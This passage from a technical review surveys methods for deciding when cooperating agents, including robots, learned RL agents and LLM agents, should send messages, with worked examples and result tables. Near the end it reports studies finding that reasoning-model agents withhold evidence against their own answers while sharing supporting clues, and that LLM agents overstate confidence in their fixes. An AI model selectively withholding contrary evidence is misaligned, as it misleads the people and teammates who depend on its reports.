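The selective agents sent 46% fewer observations but 20% more messages. An agent that sends only just enough to change the action may prompt a reply that changes it back, and then has to send some of what it left out. Roth describes the difference in reward as not significant, although the reported averages and spreads put it close to the usual 5% limit. Ignoring discounting, selection is worthwhile if

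5.56 × (cost per observation) > 0.75 × (cost per message) + 0.21

Roth also limited the size and frequency of messages, and compared the method with choosing observations at random.

| Limit | Reward with Roth's method | Reward with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| **1 observation every step** | −4.53 | −6.05 |
| **1 observation every 5 steps** | −5.59 | −9.25 |
| **5 observations every 5 steps** | −4.90 | −5.35 |

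Careful selection helped most when agents could send very little. But the method aims only for the action that the agent's full history supports, so if the agent cannot send enough to bring that action about, it may miss a smaller message that would have led to a different improvement.

### Selecting observations for robots that plan separately

Roth's agents have to evaluate joint actions over a growing tree, which limits the method to small problems. In *Optimizing Multi-Robot Communication under Bandwidth Constraints*, Marcotte, Wang and colleagues studied a task that avoids this. Several robots cross an unknown map to reach a goal, and each loses a point for every step it takes. The robots plan their routes independently, so no mismatch can arise, and they communicate only to help each other avoid dead ends.

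A robot estimates the value of an observation, such as a blocked cell, by repeatedly sampling a possible map, along with a possible position and set of beliefs for each teammate. It simulates each teammate's journey with and without the observation, and the value is the average number of steps saved. For example, if a warning would save a teammate six steps into a dead end in 60% of the simulations and none in the rest, it is worth 3.6 steps.

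The robot cannot simulate every possible message, so its algorithm, OCBC, treats the observations like slot machines with unknown payouts. It simulates sending each observation several times, accepts or rejects the one for which that choice is clearest, and uses its remaining simulations on the others. It never includes an observation that appears to have no benefit.

OCBC estimates the value of each observation separately, so it can fail when observations are useful only in combination. For example, if two blocked cells together close off a corridor but neither does so alone, the robot would assign no value to reporting either cell.

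Marcotte and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on random 10-by-10 maps in which each cell had a 30% chance of being blocked. They measured how much of the benefit of full communication each method achieved. With a penalty for each observation sent, five robots using OCBC achieved about 55% of the benefit while sending less than 1% of their observations. A version that chose only when to communicate, and sent every observation each time, achieved about 85% of the benefit while sending less than 10%. For the same benefit, OCBC sent less than a tenth as much as ConTaCT, an earlier method that also chooses only when to communicate.

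In another test, the robots took turns sending, and the whole team shared a limit of four observations per step. Teams of two did almost as well as with full communication while sending at most half as many observations. The benefit fell as the team grew to ten, partly because a robot with an important observation might have to wait several steps for its turn. OCBC did better than random selection at every team size.

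The researchers discarded maps on which sharing everything and sharing nothing gave the same result, so the trials do not show how often communication would help on an ordinary map. The robots also began with accurate knowledge of their teammates' positions and beliefs. *Constrained Bandwidth Observation Sharing for Multi-Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (Chari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still described OCBC as the state of the art.

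### Sending a suggested action instead of observations

Agents can also send suggested joint actions, as in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, described earlier. In that method, each agent keeps a list of the beliefs its teammate might hold, extends it at every step, and removes those that do not fit the latest suggestion.

Suppose agent 2 in the tiger problem has listened twice. Its belief that the tiger is behind the left door could be 0.845, 0.5 or 0.155. If agent 2 recommends opening the right door only when this belief is above 0.8, agent 1 can conclude from that recommendation that the belief is 0.845.

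Agent 1 then estimates the joint belief by multiplying the two agents' probabilities for each state and rescaling. If its own belief is also 0.845, the result is 0.967, the same as if they had pooled four "lefts". But this shortcut can exaggerate the joint belief because it double-counts anything both agents knew at the start. If both began with a belief of 0.7 and each heard one "left", the correct joint belief would be 0.927, but multiplying gives 0.967.

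The next table compares this method with full communication and with a team controlled by one agent that uses only its own observations. The figures are average discounted rewards over 2,000 runs.

| Problem (two agents) | Full communication | Suggestions | One agent's observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| **Box pushing** | 222.9 | 223.0 | 199.6 |
| **Box pushing, noisier sensors** | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 |
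| **Mars rovers** | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.4 |
| **Mars rovers, unknown start** | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| **Meeting on a 27-cell grid** | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Suggestions were less effective when many different beliefs led to the same suggestion. For rovers with an unknown start, they achieved only 45% of the gain that full communication made over relying on one agent's observations. Agents matched full communication, at 23.9, when they instead identified the part of their plan that produced the suggestion, which narrows down the sender's belief further.

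In these tests, messages are free and reliable at every step, so the results do not show when a suggestion is worth sending. A suggestion can also be longer than an observation. In the tiger problem, an agent hears one of two sounds but could suggest any of nine joint actions. The method is more likely to save bandwidth when observations are large, such as camera images.

### Choosing different content for each receiver

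*Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* estimates what each part of a message is worth to each receiver, whereas the methods described so far send everyone the same message. In its simulated road junction, a roadside unit observes three hazards and divides what it sees into eight to ten 48-bit pieces. Four receivers each choose whether to go, slow down, brake, swerve left or swerve right. The unit can send each receiver a different selection of pieces, up to a limit for that link.

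The value of a piece of a message is the receiver's expected reward with the full message minus its expected reward with that piece left out. This value can be negative because these receivers follow fixed policies and may react badly to outdated or conflicting reports, whereas a team that replans perfectly can ignore unhelpful information.

The roadside unit has no information about what each receiver has already seen, so the researchers trained a small neural network to predict these values. They delivered random selections of pieces before the receivers acted and recorded the results, which gave 100,000 training examples per run. When they instead let the receivers act on the full message and assigned the random selections afterwards, the predictions were no better than chance.

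With the correct order, the network was right about whether a piece would help or harm in 68.4% of cases, excluding pieces with very small effects. The rank correlation between predicted and reference values was only 0.302. Even so, when the limit allowed only part of the message, sending each receiver the pieces with the highest predicted values for it worked better than using one ranking for all four receivers or choosing at random. The advantage was largest under tight limits.

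Even when the link had room for the full message, sending only part of it could be better. The full message had an average value of 0.3739, compared with 0.4653 for the best selection. The researchers identified the best selection by testing every combination against reference values that a real sender would not have, so the 24% gain is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve in this test.

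Measuring a piece's value by leaving out only that piece can also undervalue duplicated information. If two pieces contain the same important warning, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero and the unit sends neither. The Shapley value instead averages a piece's contribution over every possible combination of the others, so each duplicate gets part of the credit. Using it gave slightly higher scores at every limit, but the researchers do not claim the difference is reliable.

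The test covered a single round of error-free messages. Training also relied on a simulator that could calculate each receiver's reward, and the network would need retraining if the receivers changed how they make decisions.

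## Learning when to communicate

Nearly all the triggers described so far need a model of the world, including the probability of every transition and observation. Most also need a model of what teammates might have seen and how they would respond. A designer may not have these models, and even with them the computation grows quickly. In 2009, Williamson and colleagues noted that planners computing a full policy in advance could typically handle about 2¹⁶ states (roughly 65,000) for two agents. RoboCupRescue, a simulation of rescue work after an earthquake, has about 2⁷⁰⁰ states.

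Agents can instead learn a trigger by trial and error. They still need a simulator or a safe place to practise, but the designer does not have to write down the probabilities or plan over them.

### How agents learn a gate

A learned trigger is usually a gate, a small neural network that outputs the probability of sending a message. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, trained one for four agents that search a 20-by-20 grid for targets. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. At every step:

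1. The gate receives the agent's latest observation, a summary of its earlier ones, and information about recent communication, such as how much of the message budget the agent has used.
2. The gate outputs a probability of speaking. The agent sends a message if this is above 0.5, and otherwise stays silent.
3. If the agent speaks, a second network compresses what it has seen into one of 16 learned symbols, which takes 4 bits to send.
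4. A third network chooses the agent's action, using its own observation and any messages it has received.
5. The team receives its reward, minus 0.1 for each message.

Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts all the networks together to increase the total reward. Finding a target earns 5 points, so a message that leads to one more discovery offsets the points lost by sending 50 messages.

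The gate's yes-or-no output makes training harder. A small change to the network usually leaves the decision the same, so the algorithm gets no information about which direction is an improvement. Farooq and Iqbal therefore replace the decision with a smooth approximation during training and gradually make it sharper. They add a second penalty, which grows with the gate's probability of allowing a message.

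| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Random timing | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Learned gate, no penalties | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Learned gate, both penalties | 38.8% | 800 |

The fixed schedule used about as many bits as the learned gate but succeeded much less often. Agents with random timing sent 75% more bits, using the same kind of 4-bit symbols, but did even worse. Both comparisons suggest that the gate had learned useful timing.

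The method's lead over full communication is less certain. When Farooq and Iqbal gave the full-communication team a network of equal size, its success rate rose to 36.1%. The remaining difference had a p-value of 0.048, above the 0.01 threshold they had set. They also tested the method on only one simulated task.

### The first learned gates

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, which included an influential early gate. When an agent's gate is open, the agent shares its network's internal state, and its teammates receive the average of all the states shared. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, samples both speaking and staying silent, and makes either choice more likely if high rewards follow it. These rewards included no penalty for sending messages.

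In one test of IC3Net, predators with limited vision searched a grid for a stationary prey. Predators that competed for the reward learned to stop sharing information once they had reached the prey, while those that gained from each other's success kept their communication gates open almost all the time. The agents had learned to withhold information from rivals, but they had no reason to send fewer messages within a team. Singh and colleagues suggested fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, and did so in a traffic test.

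*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) bases its trigger on an agent's own uncertainty. Each agent estimates the value of every action from its own observations. If the two highest values are close, it asks its teammates for help. A teammate replies only if its message varies enough between actions that it might affect the choice.

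For example, suppose an agent values three actions at 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8, and the threshold is 1. The gap between the top two is 2.2, so the agent acts without asking. In six StarCraft II battles, an average of 4% to 36% of agent pairs communicated at each step, and the teams won about as often as with full communication, or more often.

However, an agent that is confident but wrong never requests messages. A teammate's message might have added 3 to the second action's value, raising it to 4.6 and making that action the best. During training, Zhang and colleagues penalise messages that vary widely, which makes such reversals less likely but does not rule them out.

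*Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint (2020)* instead made the bandwidth limit a constraint on the learning problem. In event-triggered methods, an agent communicates when a measure of change exceeds a threshold. According to *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, some newer versions raise this threshold when messages are costly and lower it when coordination is critical.

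*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that IC3Net's gate stays open in fully cooperative tasks. The paper also introduced SLIM, in which agents communicate at every step without a gate. A separate network compresses their messages, so that short messages do not limit the information each agent uses for its own decisions. With the same generous bandwidth limit for both methods, SLIM succeeded in 97.2% of runs on the harder traffic task, compared with 80.6% for IC3Net. On the harder predator-prey task, SLIM needed 12.6 steps and IC3Net needed 20.1.

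SLIM also lost little performance as the limit became tighter, although Canesse and colleagues retrained every method for each limit. Their measure counts only how many numbers an agent sends, not packet headers or competition for the channel. If each message had a fixed cost, the agents would still need a rule for when to send one.

### Pricing a message by the change in belief

Another approach is to communicate when beliefs have moved far enough apart. A common measure of the difference between two beliefs, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

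D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) × ln[P(s) / Q(s)]

The sum runs over all states s. Suppose agent 1 in the tiger problem gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and agent 2 gives it 0.5. Then

D(agent 1 ‖ agent 2) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The divergence is zero if the beliefs are identical. It also depends on the order: D(agent 2 ‖ agent 1) is about 0.51.

In 2008, Williamson, Gerding and Jennings, in *A Principled Information Valuation for Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination*, used KL divergence to set a reward for sending a message. An agent compares its current belief with its belief when it last communicated, and scales the divergence to match the size of the task rewards. It then values each option as

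R = α × (task reward) + (1 − α) × (information reward)

In their example, an ambulance agent has found a trapped civilian and can either start the rescue or tell its teammate. The message has a task reward of 50 and an information reward of 301. With α = 0.7, it is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 301 ≈ 125, compared with 91 for starting the rescue, so the agent sends it. At the next step, the agent has nothing new to report, so the information reward falls to zero and the agent begins the rescue.

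The designer has to tune α by hand, and the agent's decision is sensitive to its value. If the rescue has no information reward, α = 0.8 would reverse the decision, because the message would score about 100 and the rescue 104. In the RoboCupRescue simulation, agents communicated constantly at α = 0 and rescued very few civilians, while at α = 1 they never communicated. A range of values in between brought the team close to full communication.

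The 2009 method described earlier replaced this weight with an estimated probability that the agents will coordinate. Williamson and colleagues calculated this probability from the simple difference between two beliefs in the tiger problem, and used KL divergence only for RoboCupRescue. In RoboCupRescue, the newer method earned an average reward of 32 with 35 messages, the older one earned 25 with 108 messages, and a silent team earned 26. But they set the older method's α at random, and the confidence intervals for the newer method and the silent team overlap.

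### A gate based on KL divergence

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, kept most of IC3Net's design but replaced its learned gate with a KL test. Each agent's network outputs eight probabilities, which Kaman treats as its belief about the world. Agent i communicates with agent j if

D(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) > ε

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the two agents' beliefs at the previous step. The order of the beliefs matters here. With ε = 0.5 and the tiger beliefs above, the agent that is 90% sure would stay silent (0.37), while the agent with no information would send a message (0.51).

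Kaman tested the gate on predator-prey grids, with five agents on the smaller grid and ten on the larger one. Each agent earned its own reward for reaching the prey, and there was no penalty for sending messages. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

| Gate | 10-by-10 grid | 20-by-20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 88.6% | 31% |
| KL, ε = 0.1 | 86.4% | 28% |
| KL, ε = 0.3 | 84.7% | 35% |
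| KL, ε = 0.5 | 87.4% | 42% |
| KL, ε = 1.0 | 86.9% | 35% |

On the larger grid, a middle threshold worked best. Kaman attributes this to the gate opening almost constantly at ε = 0.1 and too rarely at ε = 1.0. On the smaller grid, IC3Net did slightly better at every threshold.

The 11-point lead on the larger grid is about 2.5 times its standard error, but it comes from the best of four thresholds. The average time to finish hardly differed (73.8 steps against 75.3, with a limit of 80). Singh and colleagues had reported 52.4 steps for IC3Net on this task, a result Kaman could not reproduce. IC3Net also communicated least throughout training, so the KL gate's higher success rate came with more messages, which a fair comparison would have to penalise.

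In a third task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The KL gate stayed open at every threshold from 0.5 to 10, so the threshold could not have affected the agents' behaviour, yet average rewards ranged from −237.5 to −218.3. Other differences between training runs must have caused this variation, and they may also have affected the predator-prey results.

It is also unclear how the agents learn their beliefs. In Kaman's description, the beliefs affect behaviour only through the gate, which passes no training signal back to the network that produces them.

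### Knowing what a teammate believes

An agent needs its teammate's previous belief to apply Kaman's test. Kaman treats this belief as information that all agents already have, but it depends on the teammate's private observations. A simulator can look it up, but a real robot would have to receive it in a message. Sending eight probabilities at every step would still take much less bandwidth than sending the network's 128-number internal state, but the agents would then be sending messages even when the gate is closed.

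Williamson and colleagues' agents avoid this problem by measuring how far their current beliefs are from the ones they last shared. This distance overestimates the disagreement with a teammate if the teammate has since seen the same things, and underestimates it if the teammate has seen something different.

Even an exact measure of the difference would not show whether a message is useful. In Williamson and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, an agent that considers only the next step should open the right door if it thinks the probability that the tiger is behind the left door is above about 0.62, and listen if that probability is between 0.38 and 0.62. The following examples assume that the agents started at 0.5 and have since gathered independent evidence.

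| Agent 1's belief in "left" | Agent 2's belief in "left" | KL divergence | Actions without a message | Actions after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.38 | Both open right | Both open right |
| 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.0008 | Agent 1 opens right, agent 2 listens | Both open right |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Both listen | Both open right |

At a threshold of 0.3, only the first pair would communicate, and it is the only pair for which a message changes nothing. The second pair's beliefs are almost the same but fall on either side of the limit, which causes a mismatch. The third pair's evidence justifies opening a door only when combined (their joint belief is 0.69), but no threshold would lead them to share it because their beliefs are identical.

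KL divergence may still be a useful guide in tasks where a large difference in beliefs usually calls for different actions. A designer would have to check whether this holds for each task.

### Training messages by their effect on decisions

Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, measure a message's effect on the receiver's choices directly. Their method, SeqComm-DFL, trains a network called a critic to estimate Q, the future reward from each action. The value of message m to a receiver with observation o is

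ΔQ = max Q(o, m, a) − max Q(o, no message, a)

where each maximum is over the receiver's actions a. Training adjusts the messages to raise the average ΔQ across all pairs of senders and receivers. This resembles the value of communication before subtracting the message cost. The agents also act in sequence. Those best placed to guide the team go first, and the others take their messages into account.

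Amoh and colleagues tested SeqComm-DFL in a simulated hospital, where three specialists treated 100 patients and each could see only the risks in their own field. Its episode rewards were between −70 and −30, compared with about −200 for OMD, an earlier method that also trains its model of the world to support good decisions. On four StarCraft maps, SeqComm-DFL won 59% to 78% of battles, 13 to 15 percentage points more than SeqComm, the earlier communication method it builds on.

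Removing the ΔQ objective reduced the win rate by 12% on one StarCraft map, and removing the sequential choice of actions reduced it by 9.1%. Amoh and colleagues report the same percentages for the hospital, so it is unclear whether the two sets of results are separate.

SeqComm-DFL learns what messages should say, but not when to send them. Every agent sends a message at every step, and messages have no cost. Adding a trigger that sends a message only if its ΔQ exceeds its cost would suppress bad news, such as a teammate's warning that the left-hand route a robot is about to take is blocked.

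| | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the message** | 10 | 3 |
| **With the message** | −5 | 3 |

The message lowers the best available value from 10 to 3, so ΔQ is −7. But it also makes the robot go right instead of left, which is worth 3 − (−5) = 8. If the critic is accurate, good and bad news balance out over many situations, so the average ΔQ is still a reasonable training objective. To evaluate a single message, an agent should compare both actions using the new information, as Roth's trigger does.

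### Silent gates, open gates and changing prices

Agents can learn to stay silent before they have learned to use messages. Early in training, messages are close to random, so receivers gain nothing from them. If each message reduces the team's reward by 0.1, the team does better by sending none, and the receivers then get no practice at interpreting messages. Introducing the penalty gradually might prevent this.

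Amoh and colleagues describe a related failure that can occur even when messages are free. If the critic learns to ignore messages, the networks that generate them receive no useful training signal. SeqComm-DFL therefore penalises the critic for giving an action nearly the same value with and without a message. The penalty could also lead the critic to give different values when the message is irrelevant, and a gate that relied on those values might then open too often.

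A designer can also make a trained gate block too many messages by setting its threshold too high. At the strictest setting Farooq and Iqbal tested, the agents sent only 200 bits per episode, and their success rate fell from 38.8% to 18.9%.

Gates that are always open usually have a simpler cause. IC3Net's cooperative agents had no reason to withhold messages, and Farooq and Iqbal's agents sent 2,891 bits per episode when neither penalty applied. With a fixed rule such as Kaman's, the threshold may be too low for the task. This problem cannot be detected from success rates alone, because a team that communicates constantly can still perform well.

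A gate can also fail when the message cost changes. The cost affects the gate only during training, so unless it is also one of the gate's inputs, the agents will keep communicating as before. Farooq and Iqbal's agents send about 200 messages per episode, which loses them 20 points at a message cost of 0.1. At a message cost of 1, they would lose 200 points, far more than the 30 to 50 points they could earn by extracting all three to five targets in an episode. An agent that calculates the value of communication can simply use the new cost in its formula.

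In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026), agents trained with lower message costs shared more information and earned higher rewards. This shows that training can adapt a team to a given message cost, but it doesn't show whether a trained team can adapt when that cost changes. A designer who expects the cost to vary could include it among the gate's inputs and train the agents over a range of costs.

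If the team has a budget instead of a price, the training algorithm can find a suitable price itself. Farooq and Iqbal tested a version that updates the price λ after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.001 × (average communication − budget))

The penalty for communicating rises while the agents exceed their budget and falls while they are below it. With this rule, the average budget violation was under 2%, compared with 8% for a fixed penalty, but the success rate was lower, at 37.9% compared with 38.8%. A new budget would still require more training.

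## Language-model agents that decide when to talk

Agents built on large language models can already read and write ordinary language, so unlike the agents in the previous section, they do not have to learn a code for their messages. But every token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money to process, both for the agent that writes the message and for each teammate that receives it. In many systems, sending a message also takes up a turn.

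A language model also has no explicit belief, such as a 0.7 probability that the tiger is on the left, so a designer has to obtain its confidence another way. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. The designer can also have the model answer several times and measure how often the answers agree, or use the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) that repeated sampling requires several runs and that companies often do not give access to token probabilities. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), broad evaluations have found no single best way to ask for confidence.

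### Weighing a question against a search

*From Assumptions to Actions* avoids a single confidence score. Its method, PCE (planner, composer, evaluator), is for agents that move around and handle objects. When a language model explains its choice of action, the explanation usually contains assumptions that it has not compared with one another. For example, it might suggest opening a cabinet because something useful could be inside. PCE makes these assumptions explicit:

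1. The planner considers the available actions, gives reasons for them and proposes one.
2. The composer extracts the assumptions from this reasoning and arranges them in a tree, adding new ones if necessary. Each assumption has a "true" and a "false" branch, and each path ends in a physical action or a message.
3. The evaluator scores every path, and the agent takes the action at the end of the best one.

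The score is

U = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

Likelihood is the model's estimate of the probability that the path's assumptions are true. Gain is its estimate of how much the action would advance the goal if they are. Cost depends on distance for a move and length for a message, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an agent is looking for a cupcake, and its teammate Bob may have seen it. This example uses made-up numbers and sets λ to 1.

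| Assumptions | Action | Likelihood | Gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupcake is in the living room | Search there | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| It is elsewhere and Bob knows where | Ask Bob | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| It is elsewhere and Bob does not know | Search the bathroom | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.33 |

The agent searches the living room. If the likelihood that the cupcake is there were only 0.4, and the other two likelihoods rose in proportion, searching there would score 0.08 and asking Bob 0.26, so the agent would send a message.

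Because the rule scores each path separately, it can undervalue an action that would help on several paths. For example, Bob might also know about a cupcake in the living room. If there is a 75% chance that he knows where the cupcake is, wherever it is, and his answer is always equally useful, asking him is worth 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.5. That is more than twice the score for searching, but the tree includes the benefit of asking on only one path.

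### Results in simulated homes

The researchers tested PCE with pairs of agents on two household tasks. In C-WAH, the agents had up to 250 steps to find three to five objects and put them in the right place, for example by loading a dishwasher. In TDW-MAT, they had 3,000 steps to transport ten objects. The four baselines relied more on dialogue. CoELA's agents exchange updates, REVECA's ask for information to check their plans, CaPo's debate a joint plan, and CoTS's use messages to search through possible joint plans. These are the results with GPT-4o mini (the July 2024 version):

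| Method | C-WAH: steps | C-WAH: messages | TDW-MAT: objects transported | TDW-MAT: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PCE** | 42.8 | 1.7 | 87.5% | 3.6 |
| **REVECA** | 46.8 | 6.0 | 81.3% | 43.8 |
| **CoELA** | 60.4 | 9.9 | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| **CaPo** | 60.8 | 8.7 | 73.3% | 70.8 |
| **CoTS** | 64.0 | 10.2 | 75.0% | 108.9 |

PCE also performed best on both tasks with two other models. In TDW-MAT, it transported 81.3% of the objects with GPT-OSS:20B and 70.8% with Gemma3:4B.

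Sending fewer messages did not always save tokens, because PCE's agents do more reasoning before they act. In TDW-MAT with GPT-4o mini, PCE used 75% more tokens in total than CoELA.

Letting PCE agents choose between acting and talking made them only 6% faster in C-WAH than agents that never sent messages, which took 45.4 steps. Agents that asked everything they usefully could before acting took 46.7. The results also depend on the settings. Changing one setting at a time produced 12 variants, five of which were slower than REVECA, and halving λ raised the average to 58.7 steps. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only ten episodes.

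In a further test, 12 people each worked with three versions of the agent. They needed 72.4 steps on average with PCE, 75.7 with an agent that never sent messages, and 114.3 with one that sent a message before every physical action. Avoiding constant messages therefore saved far more steps than adding a few useful ones, but participants trusted PCE more than the silent agent.

### Debating only when the first answer is uncertain

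Other triggers control debates, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DOWN, in which one agent answers first. The agent's confidence is the average probability it assigned to the tokens in its response, or a number it states if those probabilities are unavailable. If this confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and all three revise their answers after seeing the others' responses and confidence scores. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

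A full debate takes six calls to a model. The table shows accuracy on MUSR, a set of 756 questions about stories such as murder mysteries, using the version of DOWN that ends in a vote.

| Model | Single answer | Full debate | DOWN | Average calls with DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 1.50 |
| **Ministral 8B** | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 1.48 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 1.80 |
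| **Llama-3.3 70B** | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 1.02 |
| **Qwen-2.5 72B** | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 1.28 |

DOWN matched or beat full debate with far fewer calls, but not with every model. On StrategyQA, a second set of 229 questions, it beat full debate with three of the models but scored more than two points lower with Ministral and Qwen.

The trigger does not explain all of these gains. Llama-3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls per question, so it debated only about three of the 756 MUSR questions. Its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with a single answer, or about 11 more correct answers. Most of that improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps a difference in the instructions for the first answer.

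Skipping debates can improve accuracy because agents sometimes talk one another out of correct answers. Half of GPT-4o mini's answer changes during full debate were from right to wrong, compared with a third under DOWN. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where models identify how arguments relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse. Debate clearly helped on balance when the first prediction was uncertain, but when confidence was high, 62% of the changes were harmful. A confidence threshold limited debate to 14% of cases. A later system, in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), also uses token probabilities to decide when to move from one agent to several.

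DOWN's threshold balances accuracy against the share of debates skipped and does not depend on how much harm an error would do. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead had agents compare the expected benefit of asking a user a question with the burden on that user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

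The debaters in DOWN all see the same question, so they have no private observations to pool and can only correct one another's reasoning. In a team with divided information, an agent may reason correctly from what it knows and still be confident in the wrong answer, because a teammate has the fact that would change it. A trigger based on the agent's confidence in its own answer would then fail to start the exchange the team needs.

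### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A threshold of 1 − C/L works only if an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Recent tests of stated confidence found large gaps:

| Models and task | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models, several sets of questions | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, judging software fixes | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same task | 61% | 27% |
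| Gemini 3 Pro, same task | 77% | 22% |

The first row comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other rows come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which each model estimated whether a finished fix would work.

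A designer cannot correct this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error varies with the task and the model. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death to within a year, the models reported 34.2% confidence but had a 9.6% chance of being right. On easier science and reading questions, most models were underconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured how well models predicted their own success on computer terminal tasks, and found overconfidence of 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two best calibrated, but it was underconfident in all four question categories. Five of the 15 did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence on each four-choice question.

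A useful trigger also needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish good answers from bad. With a confidence threshold, such an agent would always communicate or never communicate. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave a successful fix a higher score than a failed one 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 55% and Gemini 3 Pro 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

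The agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) were overconfident, but their scores were still useful for ranking. A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent their likely accuracy well internally, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Using the accuracy signal requires access to the model's internals.

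### How overconfidence changes the number of messages

In the earlier example, a message costs 2, an error costs 10 and the threshold is 0.8. Suppose the agent's true probability of being right is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 across many decisions. If the agent overstates this probability by 9 points, as in the 11-model test, it communicates only when the true probability is below 0.71.

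The next table shows the effect of different errors. Its last column adds message cost to the expected loss from errors when the agent stays silent.

| Error in stated confidence | Decisions with a message | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points too low | 78% | 1.68 |
| None | 60% | 1.60 |
| 9 points too high | 42% | 1.68 |
| 13 points too high | 34% | 1.77 |
| 38 points too high | 0% | 2.50 |
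| Any, if the agent always communicates | 100% | 2.00 |

A small error changes the number of messages considerably but adds little to the total cost, because it affects only close decisions. But once overconfidence exceeds 20 points, the trigger is worse than always communicating. At 38 points, the gap for both GPT-5.2-Codex and Qwen3.5-9B, the agent never sends a message.

Raising the threshold to 0.89 would fully correct an error of 9 points. Raising it would not fully correct an error of 38 points, because the agent would report 100% whenever its true probability was 0.62 or higher. The best possible rule would be to communicate whenever stated confidence is below 100%, and its average cost would still be 1.92, hardly better than constant communication. Small models may often have this problem. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9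 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

### Teams whose members hold different facts

Several recent tests give each agent different private information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems in which the facts all the agents share suggest a wrong answer and the private facts together reveal the right one. Across 15 models, teams were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

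In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in problems based on real legal, financial, medical and software documents. Dividing the key facts among team members lowered the success rate of eight models by 22.9 points on average. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find those facts in longer documents.

One cause is that agents hold back evidence against their own answers. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared each agent's public statements with its private answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold contrary ones. The older GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion, although it was worse at using the clues.

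Mansuri and colleagues also modelled when a team can recover from a wrong majority. Agents that disagree with the majority must hide their view less often than

c* = γ / (γ + a)

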